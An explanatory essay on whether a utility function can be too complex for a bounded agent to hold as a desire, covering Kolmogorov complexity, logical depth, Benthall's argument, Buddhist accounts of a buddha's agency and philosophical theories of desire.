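# Can a utility function be too complex for an agent to represent, and what follows for ascribing goals to bounded agents?

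## What is a utility function, and how is its complexity measured?

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, or to each whole history of events, with higher numbers for what an agent prefers. Economists use utility functions to describe consumers, decision theorists use them to work out what rational choice requires, and computer scientists use them to specify what an artificial agent should pursue. Textbook examples cover only a few outcomes, such as three holiday destinations or two kinds of weather, but the definition sets no limit on size. A function over all the ways a life could go may have more distinct values than any brain or computer could store, and it is unclear what it would mean to attribute that function to a creature of limited size. Sebastian Benthall argued in 2014 that a utility function too complex for an agent to represent cannot be what the agent desires.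 Whether he was right depends partly on how we measure complexity, and the available measures give different results.

### From preferences to numbers

Decision theorists derive a utility function from an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent can compare any two options in a finite set (completeness). Suppose also that whenever it ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, it ranks C at least as high as A (transitivity). Its preferences then rank the options from worst to best, with ties allowed. An ordinal utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for higher-ranked options and equal numbers for ties. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 900 represents the same preferences as 1, 2, 3.

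A ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine choices under risk. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose being dry but encumbered is worth 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella is now better, with an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4. Because the gaps between the utilities can change which act is best, something about the agent has to determine them.

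John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that preferences over lotteries can determine the relative sizes of the differences in utility between outcomes. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. The general theorem, set out in full in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), covers an agent with preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes. It adds two conditions to completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same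 proportion, preserves their order. The agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

This theorem proves that a utility function representing the agent's preferences exists, whether or not anything inside the agent stores, computes or consults the numbers. Conclusions about the agent's psychology require a further premise, the "Reality Condition", that an agent who can be represented as having certain utilities and degrees of belief really has them. Jean Hampton, Lyle Zynda, and Christopher Meacham with Jonathan Weisberg all deny that being representable this way is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, the same agent can also be represented as having degrees of belief that break the laws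 of probability and as failing to maximise expected utility.

An agent acts according to its policy, a rule that fixes its action after each history of actions and observations. A single policy can maximise many different utility functions. For example, an agent that always presses the left button maximises a function that counts left presses, but it also maximises that count plus any term, however complex, that depends only on things the button cannot affect.

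### Length

Kolmogorov complexity, written K, is the standard measure of how much information it takes to specify something. For a string x, K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print x and halt. A very short program can print a million ones, but printing the results of a million coin tosses almost always takes about a million bits, because no program does much better than listing them. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) extends the measure to other objects by encoding them as strings in a standard way. A natural measure of a utility function's complexity is the length of the shortest program that takes a description of an outcome and returns its utility.

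Switching to a different computer or programming language changes K by at most an additive constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two. The constant does not grow with the object, so it hardly matters for something millions of bits long. But it can exceed the difference in K between two very short functions, so which of them is simpler may depend on the machine.

The complexity of an agent's preferences has to mean the complexity of the simplest utility function that represents them, because more complex functions can represent the same preferences. For example, multiplying every utility by a positive constant with a million random digits changes no preference between lotteries, but a program that returns the new values must contain those digits.

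Suppose outcomes differ in twenty yes-or-no attributes, giving 2^20 possible outcomes, a little over a million. A strict ranking of them is one of (2^20)! possible orders, so specifying an arbitrary one takes log2((2^20)!) bits, about 19.5 million, or 2.4 megabytes. Some rankings have much shorter programs, but there are far fewer short programs than rankings, so fewer than one ranking in a hundred thousand has a program even twenty bits shorter than that.

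A lexicographic ranking is one of the few that have a short description. The agent compares outcomes on the most important attribute first and looks at the next only to break ties. Specifying the ranking requires the order of importance of the twenty attributes, which takes log2(20!), or about 61 bits, and whether yes or no is better for each attribute, which takes another 20. The total is about 81 bits, plus a fixed program to interpret them. The utility of an outcome can be a binary number with one digit per attribute, most important first, where the digit is 1 if the outcome has the better answer and 0 otherwise. Like the utility function for the arbitrary ranking, this one has a different value for every outcome.

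So the number of distinctions an agent draws is a poor guide to the complexity of its utility function. *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions* (Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) studies agents who choose by checklist. Such an agent takes a list of properties in order and at each step discards the options that lack the property, unless all the remaining options lack it. Its choices always maximise some preference relation, and twenty properties are enough to distinguish about a million (2^20) outcomes. Because a property in the paper's theorem can be any set of alternatives, a checklist can also reproduce an arbitrary ranking: the first property is "in the top half of the ranking", the second divides each half in two, and so on. This takes few steps but saves no storage, because each property needs a separate yes or no for every outcome, and twenty such lists come to about 21 million bits.

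The lexicographic example also depends on its attributes being yes-or-no. Mandler and colleagues note that if an agent ranks bundles of two goods whose amounts vary continuously, and uses the second good only to break ties in the first, then no utility function represents its preferences.

### Time and depth

K does not depend on how long a program runs. A hash function is a fixed procedure that scrambles its input into an output of set length. Suppose the utility of an outcome is the number produced by hashing its description, then hashing the result, and so on, 2^80 times in all. The program that computes this utility is short because it contains only the hash function and a counter, but at a billion hashes a second it needs about 38 million years to evaluate one outcome.

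That figure assumes that no shortcut exists, which is very hard to prove. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself*, traces the difficulty to the open question of whether P equals PSPACE, or whether every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory can also be solved in a modest amount of time. The difficulty applies to the iterated hash because it uses very little memory.

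Charles Bennett, a physicist and information theorist, introduced a measure of this second kind of complexity in 1988. The logical depth of an object is, roughly, the running time of its shortest program. That rough version is unstable, because a program a few bits longer might run enormously faster, so Bennett's definition has two parameters. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps can itself be compressed by at least s bits.

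Either depth or K can be high while the other is low. A random string has high K and little depth, because its shortest program contains the string and prints it. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, illustrates low K and great depth with a chess endgame table, which lists every position with only a few pieces left as won, drawn or lost. The rules of chess determine every entry, so the table has a short program, but filling it in takes a great deal of computation.

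Some functions cannot be computed, however much time is available. A function is computable if some program gives its value for every input, to any required precision, in finite time. If each outcome includes a printed computer program, a utility function could assign 1 to an outcome whose program would eventually halt and 0 to one whose program would run for ever. This function is well defined and can be stated in one sentence, but Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no program computes it.

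K is incomputable, so in practice, as Hutter notes, researchers approximate it, for instance with ordinary compression methods. Compressing a function gives an upper bound on its complexity, but failing to compress it proves little, since a much shorter program may exist that nobody has found. The counting argument shows that nearly all rankings of a million outcomes require long programs, but it does not show that any particular ranking does.

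### Four ways to exceed an agent

A bounded agent has finite memory and finite time to compute. Some utility functions are too long for it to state. For example, an agent with one megabyte of memory is too small to state nearly every ranking of a million outcomes. Other functions are short but too slow to evaluate, like the iterated hash. Others are quick to evaluate but too hard to maximise, such as a function that gives 1 to the single 80-bit code that opens a lock and 0 to every other code. Finding that code takes perhaps 2^80 attempts. If a utility function is uncomputable, more memory and time do not help.

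A longer input can reduce the computing time an agent needs, so the objections "too long" and "too slow" partly overlap. Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defines work-bounded complexity as the length of the shortest input that lets a system reach its target within a given amount of work. In the worked example, a procedure searches through strings of n bits for the one that passes a test. A hint that supplies the first k bits cuts the worst case from 2^n tests to 2^(n−k). For the 80-bit lock, a 50-bit hint leaves about a billion tests, which a fast computer might finish in a second. With less time available, the agent needs a longer input, so the same target is more complex by this measure.

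A utility function can also be hard to maximise for reasons unrelated to the function itself. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI chooses actions to maximise its expected total reward, so its utility function simply adds up rewards. Yet its actions are only limit-computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right action, but there is in general no way to tell when they have settled. The difficulty arises because AIXI must weigh every possible environment to calculate its expected reward.

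Writers sometimes mean different things when they call a goal complex. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) makes "goal complexity" one of four dimensions for classifying AI agents, and suggests measuring it by Kolmogorov complexity, entropy, computational resources or the number of interacting components. Kolmogorov complexity and computational resources can rank two goals in opposite orders. The arbitrary ranking takes millions of bits to describe but, once stored, only a single lookup to evaluate, whereas the iterated hash has a short program that takes 38 million years to run. The claim that a goal is too complex for an agent is therefore indefinite unless it specifies which resource the agent would run out of.

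### Table, rule and description

The form in which the agent is assumed to represent the function also matters. A chess program can store the endgame table, which takes a lot of memory but lets it look up a position's value immediately. It can instead store only the rules of chess and a search procedure, which takes little memory but is slow to run because the program must generate each value when it needs one. Or it can store only the phrase "the result of perfect play from here", which defines a value for every position without providing any of those values.

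People fall back on holding a function by description when they try to say what they value. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* says that a person's utility function probably has no simple specification, and that the person would not know it if it had one. It proposes defining the utility of a possible world as how good the person would judge that world to be after an idealised process of reflection. This definition takes only one sentence, even though the function's K can be huge, because it points to the person and the process of reflection, which hold whatever information the function contains.

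Whether a specification is a rule for computing utilities or only a description of them can depend on how long the machine using it can run. Bennett calls an object "ambitious" if it causes a computer to carry out a long but terminating computation and contains no evidence that the computation has taken place. The program for the iterated hash is ambitious. A machine with 38 million years can use it to compute utilities, but for a machine with a week it only describes them. The definition of the halting function is only a description for every machine, because no machine can compute that function.

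So an agent with one megabyte of memory cannot store a typical ranking of a million outcomes, or any rule that would generate it, but it can easily store the words "the ranking printed in that book".

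## What is the argument that some utility functions are too complex to be desires?

We need to know what it takes to have a goal before we can say whether an agent that stores the words "the ranking printed in that book" has that ranking as a goal. Benthall offers a definition in *Autonomy, utility, and desire; against consequentialism in AI design*, posted online on 3 December 2014. He was writing for people who worried whether an artificial agent would keep to the goals its designers gave it. He thought their habit of calling every kind of goal a "utility function" hid distinctions they needed.

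### Three kinds of goal

Benthall calls an agent autonomous if it has sensors and actuators, an internal representation of its goals (which he calls its desires), and an internal planning function. The planning function uses the agent's sensations and desires to choose the actions whose expected outcomes are most desirable.

He distinguishes desires from empirical goals, which an observer might infer by watching the agent over a long period, and from reflective goals, which the agent might settle on if it ran a process for modifying its own goals. Suppose a cleaning robot stores a single goal, a floor free of dust. It runs on solar power, and in winter it spends so much time by the window that someone who watched it for months might conclude that it seeks sunlight. If the robot could revise its goals, it might notice that dust bothers the household only because it makes people cough, and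 settle on clean air instead. A clean floor is its desire, sunlight its empirical goal and clean air its reflective goal. Each goal could be written as a utility function, and the three functions would sometimes assign the highest utility to different actions.

Benthall objects to an inference he had heard others make, that because a utility function can characterise the behaviour of any agent, every agent has a utility function. He does not dispute the premise, but he objects that the conclusion follows only if desires, empirical goals and reflective goals are the same thing. He expects his opponents to invoke von Neumann's theorem, which supports at most the premise.

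Even when a goal is simple, behaving as if one had it does not imply desiring it. A lamp that switches on at dusk behaves as if it valued light in the dark, but it represents no goal, so by Benthall's definition it has no desire. Complexity supports a stronger claim. A more elaborate lamp could have the desire this one lacks, but an agent of limited size could not have certain utility functions as its desire, however it was designed.

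### The steps of the argument

Benthall states the argument in two sentences. Written out, the negative half goes as follows:

1. An agent's desire is its internal representation of its goals.
2. An agent cannot represent internally what exceeds its capacity to represent.
3. For any bounded agent, some utility functions exceed that capacity, because of their Kolmogorov complexity, their running time or their logical depth.
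4. So for any bounded agent, there are utility functions that cannot be its desire.

The positive half concerns what an observer may still attribute to the agent:

5. An agent's empirical goal is the goal an observer would infer from its behaviour over a long period.
6. An agent's internal make-up and its place in the world can be such that it acts as if it desired something it cannot represent.
7. An observer could then ascribe the corresponding utility function to it.
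8. So a function too complex to be an agent's desire can still be its empirical goal.

Benthall stipulates "for the sake of argument" that a desire is an internal representation (1). Philosophers who think a desire is a pattern in an agent's behavior would reject this as an account of desire, but it cannot be false as a statement of how he uses the word. The claim that an agent cannot represent what exceeds its capacity (2) is close to a tautology. So the negative half depends on whether some functions exceed the agent's capacity (3).

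Some utility functions take too long to describe for a given agent to represent them. For example, a one-megabyte agent cannot represent nearly all rankings of a million outcomes, because their descriptions are too long. Nick Bostrom made a similar point in 2012, that a very unintelligent system might be incapable of very complex motivations.

Running time and logical depth are harder to fit into this argument, because an agent could store the short program for the iterated hash however long it takes to run. Benthall lists both alongside Kolmogorov complexity without explaining how a shortage of time could stop an agent from representing something. His third condition for autonomy, that the planning function must use the agent's desires to compare outcomes, suggests an explanation. An agent with a week to decide cannot compute even one value with the hash program. If a desire must be a representation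 that the planner can use, a function that takes too long to compute cannot be a desire.

This requirement is stronger than the definition Benthall gives, and it also weakens his argument from length. Suppose the one-megabyte agent can open the book and compare any two outcomes. Its planner can then use the phrase "the ranking printed in that book", although the ranking would not fit in its memory. Benthall could reply that the agent represents only the phrase, and that the ranking is in the book. But then he needs a rule for when a short description of a large goal counts as a representation of that goal, and he does not give one in the post.

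The positive half of the argument includes the claim that an agent can act as if it had a desire it cannot represent (6). This claim is about which agents and environments are possible, so one would test it by building or simulating such an agent. Benthall supports it only with an example from Buddhism.

The claim that an observer could ascribe the function (7) is hard to reconcile with a remark Benthall makes in passing. He says he would argue that it is often impossible to infer an agent's empirical goals from its behaviour, but he drops the point as a distraction. It matters more than he allows, because if an empirical goal is whatever an observer would infer, and observers often cannot infer one, then many agents have no definite empirical goal. For example, many functions would still fit the agent that always presses the left button, however long an observer watched it.

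An observer with no more memory than the agent could not write down the function it was ascribing either. An observer with more memory could, but it would still need a reason to prefer the complex function to a simpler one that fits the same behaviour.

### A being without desires

Benthall came to the argument partly through an interest in Buddhism. In the Mahāyāna tradition, a bodhisattva is someone who has vowed to reach awakening for the sake of all beings. Benthall asks how, if an enlightened agent has no desires, anyone could program a "bodhisattva AI" whose only motivation was the enlightenment of all beings. He answers the objection that this motivation is itself a desire by arguing that the utility function describing such a being's conduct may be too complex for the being to represent. It would act as if it desired everyone's good, with spontaneous compassion and without planning.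 One commenter, apparently answering his question whether an agent could lack an internal representation of its desires, suggested "Human infants, perhaps."

Benthall names no particular text, but one Buddhist scripture that fits his description is the Mahāyāna sūtra *The Ornament of the Light of Awareness* (English translation, 84000, 2015). It compares a buddha to a great drum that hangs out of sight above a palace in the heaven of the Thirty-Three gods. When the gods lose themselves in pleasure, the drum sounds and reminds them that everything they enjoy is impermanent. When demigods attack and the gods are losing, its sound frightens the attackers away. The drum is "with no mind, without intention", and its sound arises from the gods' own past merit. In the same way, people hear a buddha's teaching according to their past actions and their aspirations. The drum represents no goal, and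 much of what makes its timing apt lies in the gods themselves, but someone who watched it long enough might conclude that its goal was to protect them.

Near the beginning of the sūtra, however, the Buddha has a goal and a plan for reaching it. He decides to give a teaching that will strengthen the bodhisattvas, and plans to emit a great light so that they will gather and ask for it. In the introduction to the translation, Mattia Salvini calls the combination of a mind free of intentions and teachings suited to every listener a "seeming paradox", to which Buddhist authors have offered different solutions.

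Modern scholars also disagree about what goes on in a buddha's mind, and Finnigan (2011), in *Buddhist metaethics*, contrasts two views. Damien Keown holds that ethical conduct requires choice. In his central example, the newly awakened Buddha surveys the world out of compassion and agrees to teach only at the third request. Keown takes this to show that the Buddha recognised alternatives and decided between them. John Dunne finds almost the opposite view in two Indian philosophers. For Dharmakīrti, who wrote in the seventh century, concepts are a form of ignorance, so a buddha perceives things but does not deliberate about them. For Candrakīrti, on Dunne's reading, nothing happens in a buddha's mind, and Dunne remarks that one might conclude that such a buddha "is simply dead".

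Finnigan's own proposal is closer to what Benthall needs. She imagines a professor who has sponsored a child for years. Each month the professor sees on the calendar that the payment is due and writes a cheque, without weighing alternatives or forming a new intention. The act is still intentional, because the professor chose to become a sponsor long ago and would endorse the payment if anyone asked. Finnigan thinks a buddha's compassion could work the same way. The buddha deliberately cultivated the disposition earlier, and it now produces the right response directly.

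This explains how an agent's make-up could guide its behavior in place of a goal it no longer consults. But it assumes that the agent once represented the goal, and the agent must still represent some things now. To respond with compassion, a buddha must see a suffering being as a suffering being. Finnigan concludes that Candrakīrti's buddha could not do this, and that Dharmakīrti's could only on a narrow reading of what counts as a concept.

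In an earlier exchange, Garfield rejected Finnigan's positive account of how a buddha acts. On Garfield's view, an ordinary person forms an intention between perceiving and acting, and a buddha does not. Maithani, in *How a Buddha Acts*, suggests that a "pro-attitude", Donald Davidson's term for any inclination to act, could take the intention's place. A buddha who sees an injured person by the road helps because the buddha has a standing inclination to care and the situation calls for it. A buddha in bed with flu still has the inclination but does nothing, so the inclination must be a lasting state of the agent. Whether it is a desire in Benthall's sense depends on whether that state represents a goal.

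Part of the disagreement is about the word "desire". Franco's *Did the Buddha Have Desires?* recounts how early Buddhists argued over whether a being free of desire could be compassionate. One text kept both ideals by assigning them to different times. In a state of great equanimity, the Buddha would not react if all living beings burned beside him, but in a state of great compassion, he trembles at the suffering of a single one. Another group, the Uttarāpathakas, thought the two ideals incompatible and concluded that the Buddha felt no compassion. Franco agrees that they are in tension, because compassion is a wish that others should not suffer and a wish is a desire. But he concludes that a compassionate Buddha had desires, and says Dharmakīrti was the first Buddhist master to accept this clearly.

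Pecchia, in *Is the Buddha Like "a Man in the Street"?*, reads the same passage differently. Dharmakīrti was answering opponents who argued that the Buddha must have had passions, since he spoke. According to Pecchia, Dharmakīrti grants that the Buddha had an aim, the benefit of others, and an intent to achieve it, but denies that he had desire in the ordinary sense, an attachment that comes from mistakes such as taking impermanent things to be permanent. She reports John Taber's objection, which counts against Franco, that Dharmakīrti was using the Buddha as a counterexample to the claim that nobody speaks without desire, and would have ruined it by conceding that the Buddha had desires.

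It hardly matters for Benthall which of them is right, because the Buddha has an aim either way. By Benthall's definition, an aim that an agent has in mind is a desire, even if it involves no craving. Traditional lists of a buddha's eighteen special qualities also suggest motivation. The list in Wisdom Library's *Maha Prajnaparamita Sastra* includes "no loss of zealousness", and *The Discourse giving the Analysis of the Topics* translates the corresponding item as not having "a loss of desire". In *Freedom from responsibility*, Christian Coseru calls the image of the selfless bodhisattva who works tirelessly yet without effort both dominant and paradoxical, but he finds support for a robust notion of agency in nearly all the major Buddhist schools.

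Buddhist authors who deny that a buddha has concepts or desires give a different reason from Benthall's. They hold that concepts and craving rest on error, not that a buddha's mind is too small. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski et al., 2022) describes the bodhisattva as pursuing omniscience, which the tradition defines as direct and simultaneous knowledge of everything throughout space and time. A being with such knowledge could represent any utility function. The bodhisattva also begins with an explicit goal, which the paper quotes as "for the sake of all sentient life, I shall achieve awakening". This vow is a short description of an enormous goal, like the phrase about the book.

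So the Buddhist case doesn't support the claim that some goals are too complex to desire. It does describe in detail an agent that acts well without consulting a goal, but a religious ideal is weak evidence that such an agent could exist.

### The logic that reconciles other people's goals

Benthall sketches a compassionate AI that would perceive the goals of other agents and adopt them as its own, perhaps only temporarily. Instead of a planner, it might have some way of reconciling the adopted goals when they conflict. Benthall calls it the "Achilles heel" of his argument that a utility function could surely characterise this reconciling logic, and that function would then in effect be the AI's desire.

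Suppose the AI controls the heating in a house where three people want three different temperatures, and it sets the average. The rule is short, and the AI stores it and uses it to decide what to do, so the rule seems to have everything a desire needs. If the AI reconciled everyone's wishes about everything, the resulting ranking of outcomes would be immensely complex, but nearly all the complexity would come from the people, and the AI's own rule could stay short.

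One commenter remarked that the AI in the sketch "tries to maximize human values" and asked whether this wasn't the standard way to program a Friendly AI, meaning one that reliably benefits people. Another replied that talk of a standard way makes no sense. The first remark is still a serious objection to Benthall, because an AI that maximises whatever people value does have a goal, which it holds by description.

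Benthall answers that the reconciling logic may belong to the whole system of agent and environment and not be represented inside the agent. He says that if the agent's desires are identical to the logic of the entire world it is part of, then it no longer has desires in his sense. It is also no longer autonomous, which he accepts because he was already looking for other classes of agent.

In the heating example, the AI might only carry proposals between the three people until they agreed. Their bargaining would then set the temperature, and the AI would contain no rule for choosing it. But the AI would still need instructions about which messages to carry and when to stop, and one could describe those as a modest desire for agreement. To leave nothing in the agent that might count as a desire, Benthall has to move all of its logic into the environment, and it is then unclear why what remains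 should count as an agent.

Doctor and colleagues make a similar claim about this limiting case. They represent an agent by the range of states it cares about, within the space of all possible states, and say that goals cease to exist if that range shrinks to a point or covers the whole space. They don't derive this claim. It also concerns how much an agent cares about, whereas Benthall's answer concerns where the logic behind the agent's behaviour is located.

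The answer also doesn't depend on complexity. Even a very simple rule would not be the agent's desire if it belonged to the agent and its surroundings together. Benthall therefore has two independent reasons for denying that an agent has a certain desire. One is that the goal is too complex for the agent to represent, and the other is that the logic behind the agent's behaviour lies partly outside it. He moves from the first to the second without saying so.

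He ends by recommending that designers of ethical AI draw on non-consequentialist ethics, which does not judge actions by their outcomes alone. His Buddhist example does not clearly support this recommendation, since Finnigan lists Mark Siderits, Paul Williams and Charles Goodman among the scholars who interpret Buddhist ethics as consequentialist. Also, an agent that represents no goals might still deserve praise or blame for what it brings about.

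None of the commenters challenged the claim about complexity. The commenter who replied in most detail found Benthall's terms hard to match to their usual definitions and asked him to relate his ideas more precisely. But this commenter thought it useful to distinguish three utility functions: one that designers code into a system, one that an observer infers from how the system works overall, and one that an observer infers for the system together with its environment. For the AI that only carries messages about the heating, the first does not exist, the second might assign high utility to agreement, and the third might assign high utility to whatever temperature the three people tend to settle on.

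## Is a desire a state inside the agent or a pattern in what it does?

Benthall defines a desire as a state inside the agent, and the negative half of his argument depends on that definition. If wanting something is instead a matter of how an agent behaves, then the goal an observer infers from the behaviour could be what the agent wants, and an agent might want things it cannot represent. Philosophers of mind have debated this mostly about belief, and many assume that the same answer applies to desire.

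### Desires as stored representations

Representationalists hold that a person believes there is beer in the fridge only if something in the person's head represents this and functions as a belief, for instance in drawing conclusions and making plans. Jerry Fodor, the best known of them, thought these representations were sentences in an innate "language of thought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates the idea with a spreadsheet. When someone types 4 into cell A1, the computer stores a formula recording that, and if column B must be twice column A, it stores another formula that puts 8 in B1. Representationalists can explain desires in the same way. The sentence "there is beer in the fridge" could go in a metaphorical "belief box" or "desire box", depending on whether the mind treats it as information or as something to bring about.

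Fodor's best argument is that people who can have one thought can normally also have related thoughts. Someone who can believe that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi, for example, can normally also believe that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. This is easy to explain if thoughts have parts that the mind can rearrange, and much harder to explain if each thought is a separate state with no structure. Desires seem to work the same way, since a child who can want her brother to chase the dog can also want the dog to chase her brother.

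What an agent stores can also matter when two agents usually do the same thing. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, compares two ways of diagnosing a dead appliance. A novice believes that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in, and infers that the plug needs checking. An expert simply follows the rule "if it doesn't start, check the plug". Both check the plug, but Cummins expects the novice to be slower and to make different kinds of mistake.

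A representationalist about desire can accept the negative half of Benthall's argument. On that view, the positive half describes only an agent that acts as if it had the goal but doesn't want it. Timothy Schroeder reaches a similar position from neuroscience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), he holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. On his account, a creature can desire only what it can represent, though it might have desires without being able to move or feel.

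### What a finite head can hold

Philosophers noticed long before Benthall that a finite brain cannot store all the beliefs we credit people with. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, gives the example of Cynthia, who believes there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on. Even without that series, she has something like a billion beliefs about the beer, counting every combination of nine features, such as brand, price and location, with ten possible values each.

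Representationalists responded by dividing beliefs into core beliefs, which the mind stores, and tacit beliefs, which a person can quickly derive from the core ones. If Cynthia stores only "there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door", she can derive the related tacit beliefs with a little general knowledge. Benthall also starts from a limit on storage but concludes that the agent lacks the desire, whereas these philosophers kept the beliefs and dropped the requirement that each one have its own representation.

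The same approach works for some preferences. The million or so outcomes that differ in twenty yes-or-no attributes form about 550 billion pairs, and an agent with a complete ranking has a preference about every pair. A one-megabyte agent could not store these preferences separately. But if the ranking is lexicographic, the agent can work out its preference about any pair from 81 bits and a short rule for comparing outcomes, so nearly all its preferences are tacit.

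Almost no arbitrary ranking has such a core, because almost none has a description short enough to fit in the agent's memory. Tacit beliefs avoid this difficulty because we credit people with them only where they follow from something the person already has in mind. Appealing to tacit preferences therefore greatly extends what a small agent can want, but only to utility functions with short descriptions. For the others, the negative half of Benthall's argument still holds.

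Benthall could also use swift derivation as the rule he lacked for deciding when a short description of a large goal counts as representing it. An agent that stores only the words "the ranking printed in that book" cannot derive any comparison until it opens the book, so it does not hold the ranking even tacitly. An agent that stores the program for the iterated hash can derive every utility, but not swiftly. Under this rule, excessive length and running time both rule out a desire because they keep the agent from deriving the comparisons its planner needs from what it stores.

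Schwitzgebel thinks swift derivation is too generous a test for belief. Most people know that a number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3, so they can quickly work out that 112 is not. But it seems wrong to say that they believed this before doing the sum, when they were only disposed to believe it. Similarly, a traveller who has never compared Riga with Tallinn may work out in a few seconds that she would rather visit Riga, and it is unclear whether she preferred Riga all along. If she did not, an agent with a million outcomes to rank has very few preferences at any one time, even if its rule for ranking them is simple.

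He also objects that no evidence from cognitive science supports a sharp division between core and tacit beliefs, and that it would be hard to test for one. People might answer questions about Lucky Lager faster than questions about beer, but the time it takes to process the words could explain that. This is a good reason for caution about people, but it has less force for a program whose memory an engineer can read, because the engineer can see whether the program stores a ranking or generates it from a rule.

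### Desires as dispositions

The most widely held theory of desire does not require the agent to store its goal. On this theory, to want something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Pineda-Oliva's *Defending the motivational theory of desire* is a recent paper that defends a view of this kind. In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker paired the theory with a matching account of belief, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were true.

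The best case for dispositionalism comes from imagining agents whose insides we know nothing about. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, describes visitors from the star Beta Hydri who readily trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum. They plan ways to get more molybdenum, feel something like pleasure when they succeed, and think well of others who make the same trade. Anyone who dealt with them would say they valued molybdenum over gold, without needing to look inside their heads. In Schwitzgebel's reverse case, a brain scanner finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" in Andi's belief box, but she guesses three feet when asked and is astonished when a zookeeper corrects her. It would be odd to insist that she had believed it all along.

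A disposition to act is not enough for a desire. A woman who stutters is disposed to stutter, but she need not want to. Requiring the agent to believe that its action will have the result deals with that case, but not with one described by Dennis Stampe. In his example, a tennis player's belief that serving a certain way will cause a double fault makes him so nervous that he serves that way. An older objection goes back at least to Roderick Chisholm. A person who expects rain will take an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry, so no single belief or desire goes with any particular behaviour, and one cannot define belief without mentioning desire, or desire without mentioning belief.

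Schwitzgebel (2024), *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing*, treats a desire as a set of dispositions to feel and think as well as to act. For a father to want his daughter to do well at school is for him to be disposed to encourage her, to be disappointed when she fails, and to reject plans that would get in her way. Because this account is not purely behavioural, Chisholm's objection has less force against it. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that Schwitzgebel's parallel changes to the theory of belief do not succeed. One worry is that these dispositions look like effects of a desire, so a representationalist can accept them all and still ask what causes them. Schwitzgebel answers that there may be no single cause. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he accuses his opponents of "reifying a cartoon sketch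 of the mind".

A dispositionalist can accept Benthall's use of the word "desire" but will deny that the negative half of his argument is about wanting. On the dispositionalist's view, the positive half is stronger than Benthall made it, because an agent robustly disposed to act, think and feel as if it had a goal has that goal. But on Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism, behaviour alone only partly qualifies an agent as having a goal. Benthall's bodhisattva, who acts for everyone's good without planning or craving, would have some of the relevant dispositions and lack others. Schwitzgebel calls such cases "in-between" and thinks it is not quite right either to say that the agent has the attitude or to deny it.

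### The chess program and its queen

Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually expect to chase that queen around the board. But nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The designer ascribed a belief about what to do, but could just as naturally have said that the program wanted to get its queen out early.

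Dennett modelled a theory of mind on such remarks. We can predict a diver's path from the laws of physics, and a jogger's pulse from what the heart does. To predict that someone will board up her windows before a hurricane, we ascribe beliefs and desires to her and work out what she would rationally do. Dennett calls this "the intentional stance", and holds that an agent has whatever beliefs and desires best capture the pattern in its behaviour when viewed this way. He accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess program therefore has beliefs and desires. The theory is attractive because the pattern is real. An observer who could calculate the movement of every particle in the woman's body, but never thought of her as wanting to protect her house, would miss what her phone calls and her boarded windows have in common.

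Cummins thinks that Dennett is right about the usefulness of such talk but wrong not to ask what explains it. He describes several ways a program might bring its queen out early. It might have a rule to deploy its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances, which happen to arise early in the game. In that case the program does construct the goal "deploy the queen" as it runs, though no line of code mentions it. Or the program might consider its lesser pieces first and turn to the queen only if none of them has a good move. If its scoring method rewards aggression, which is rarely possible in the opening, it will turn to the queen too soon.

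In another version, the program uses weak tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights. Here Cummins places the goal in the environment, and adds, "Indeed, it's the opponent's goal!" Benthall similarly suggested that the logic behind his compassionate AI's behaviour might belong to the agent and its surroundings together. The chess case shows that this is possible in an ordinary machine. It also shows why ascribing the goal to the program is risky, since someone who relied on its supposed desire to bring its queen out early might predict its games well against experts but badly against beginners.

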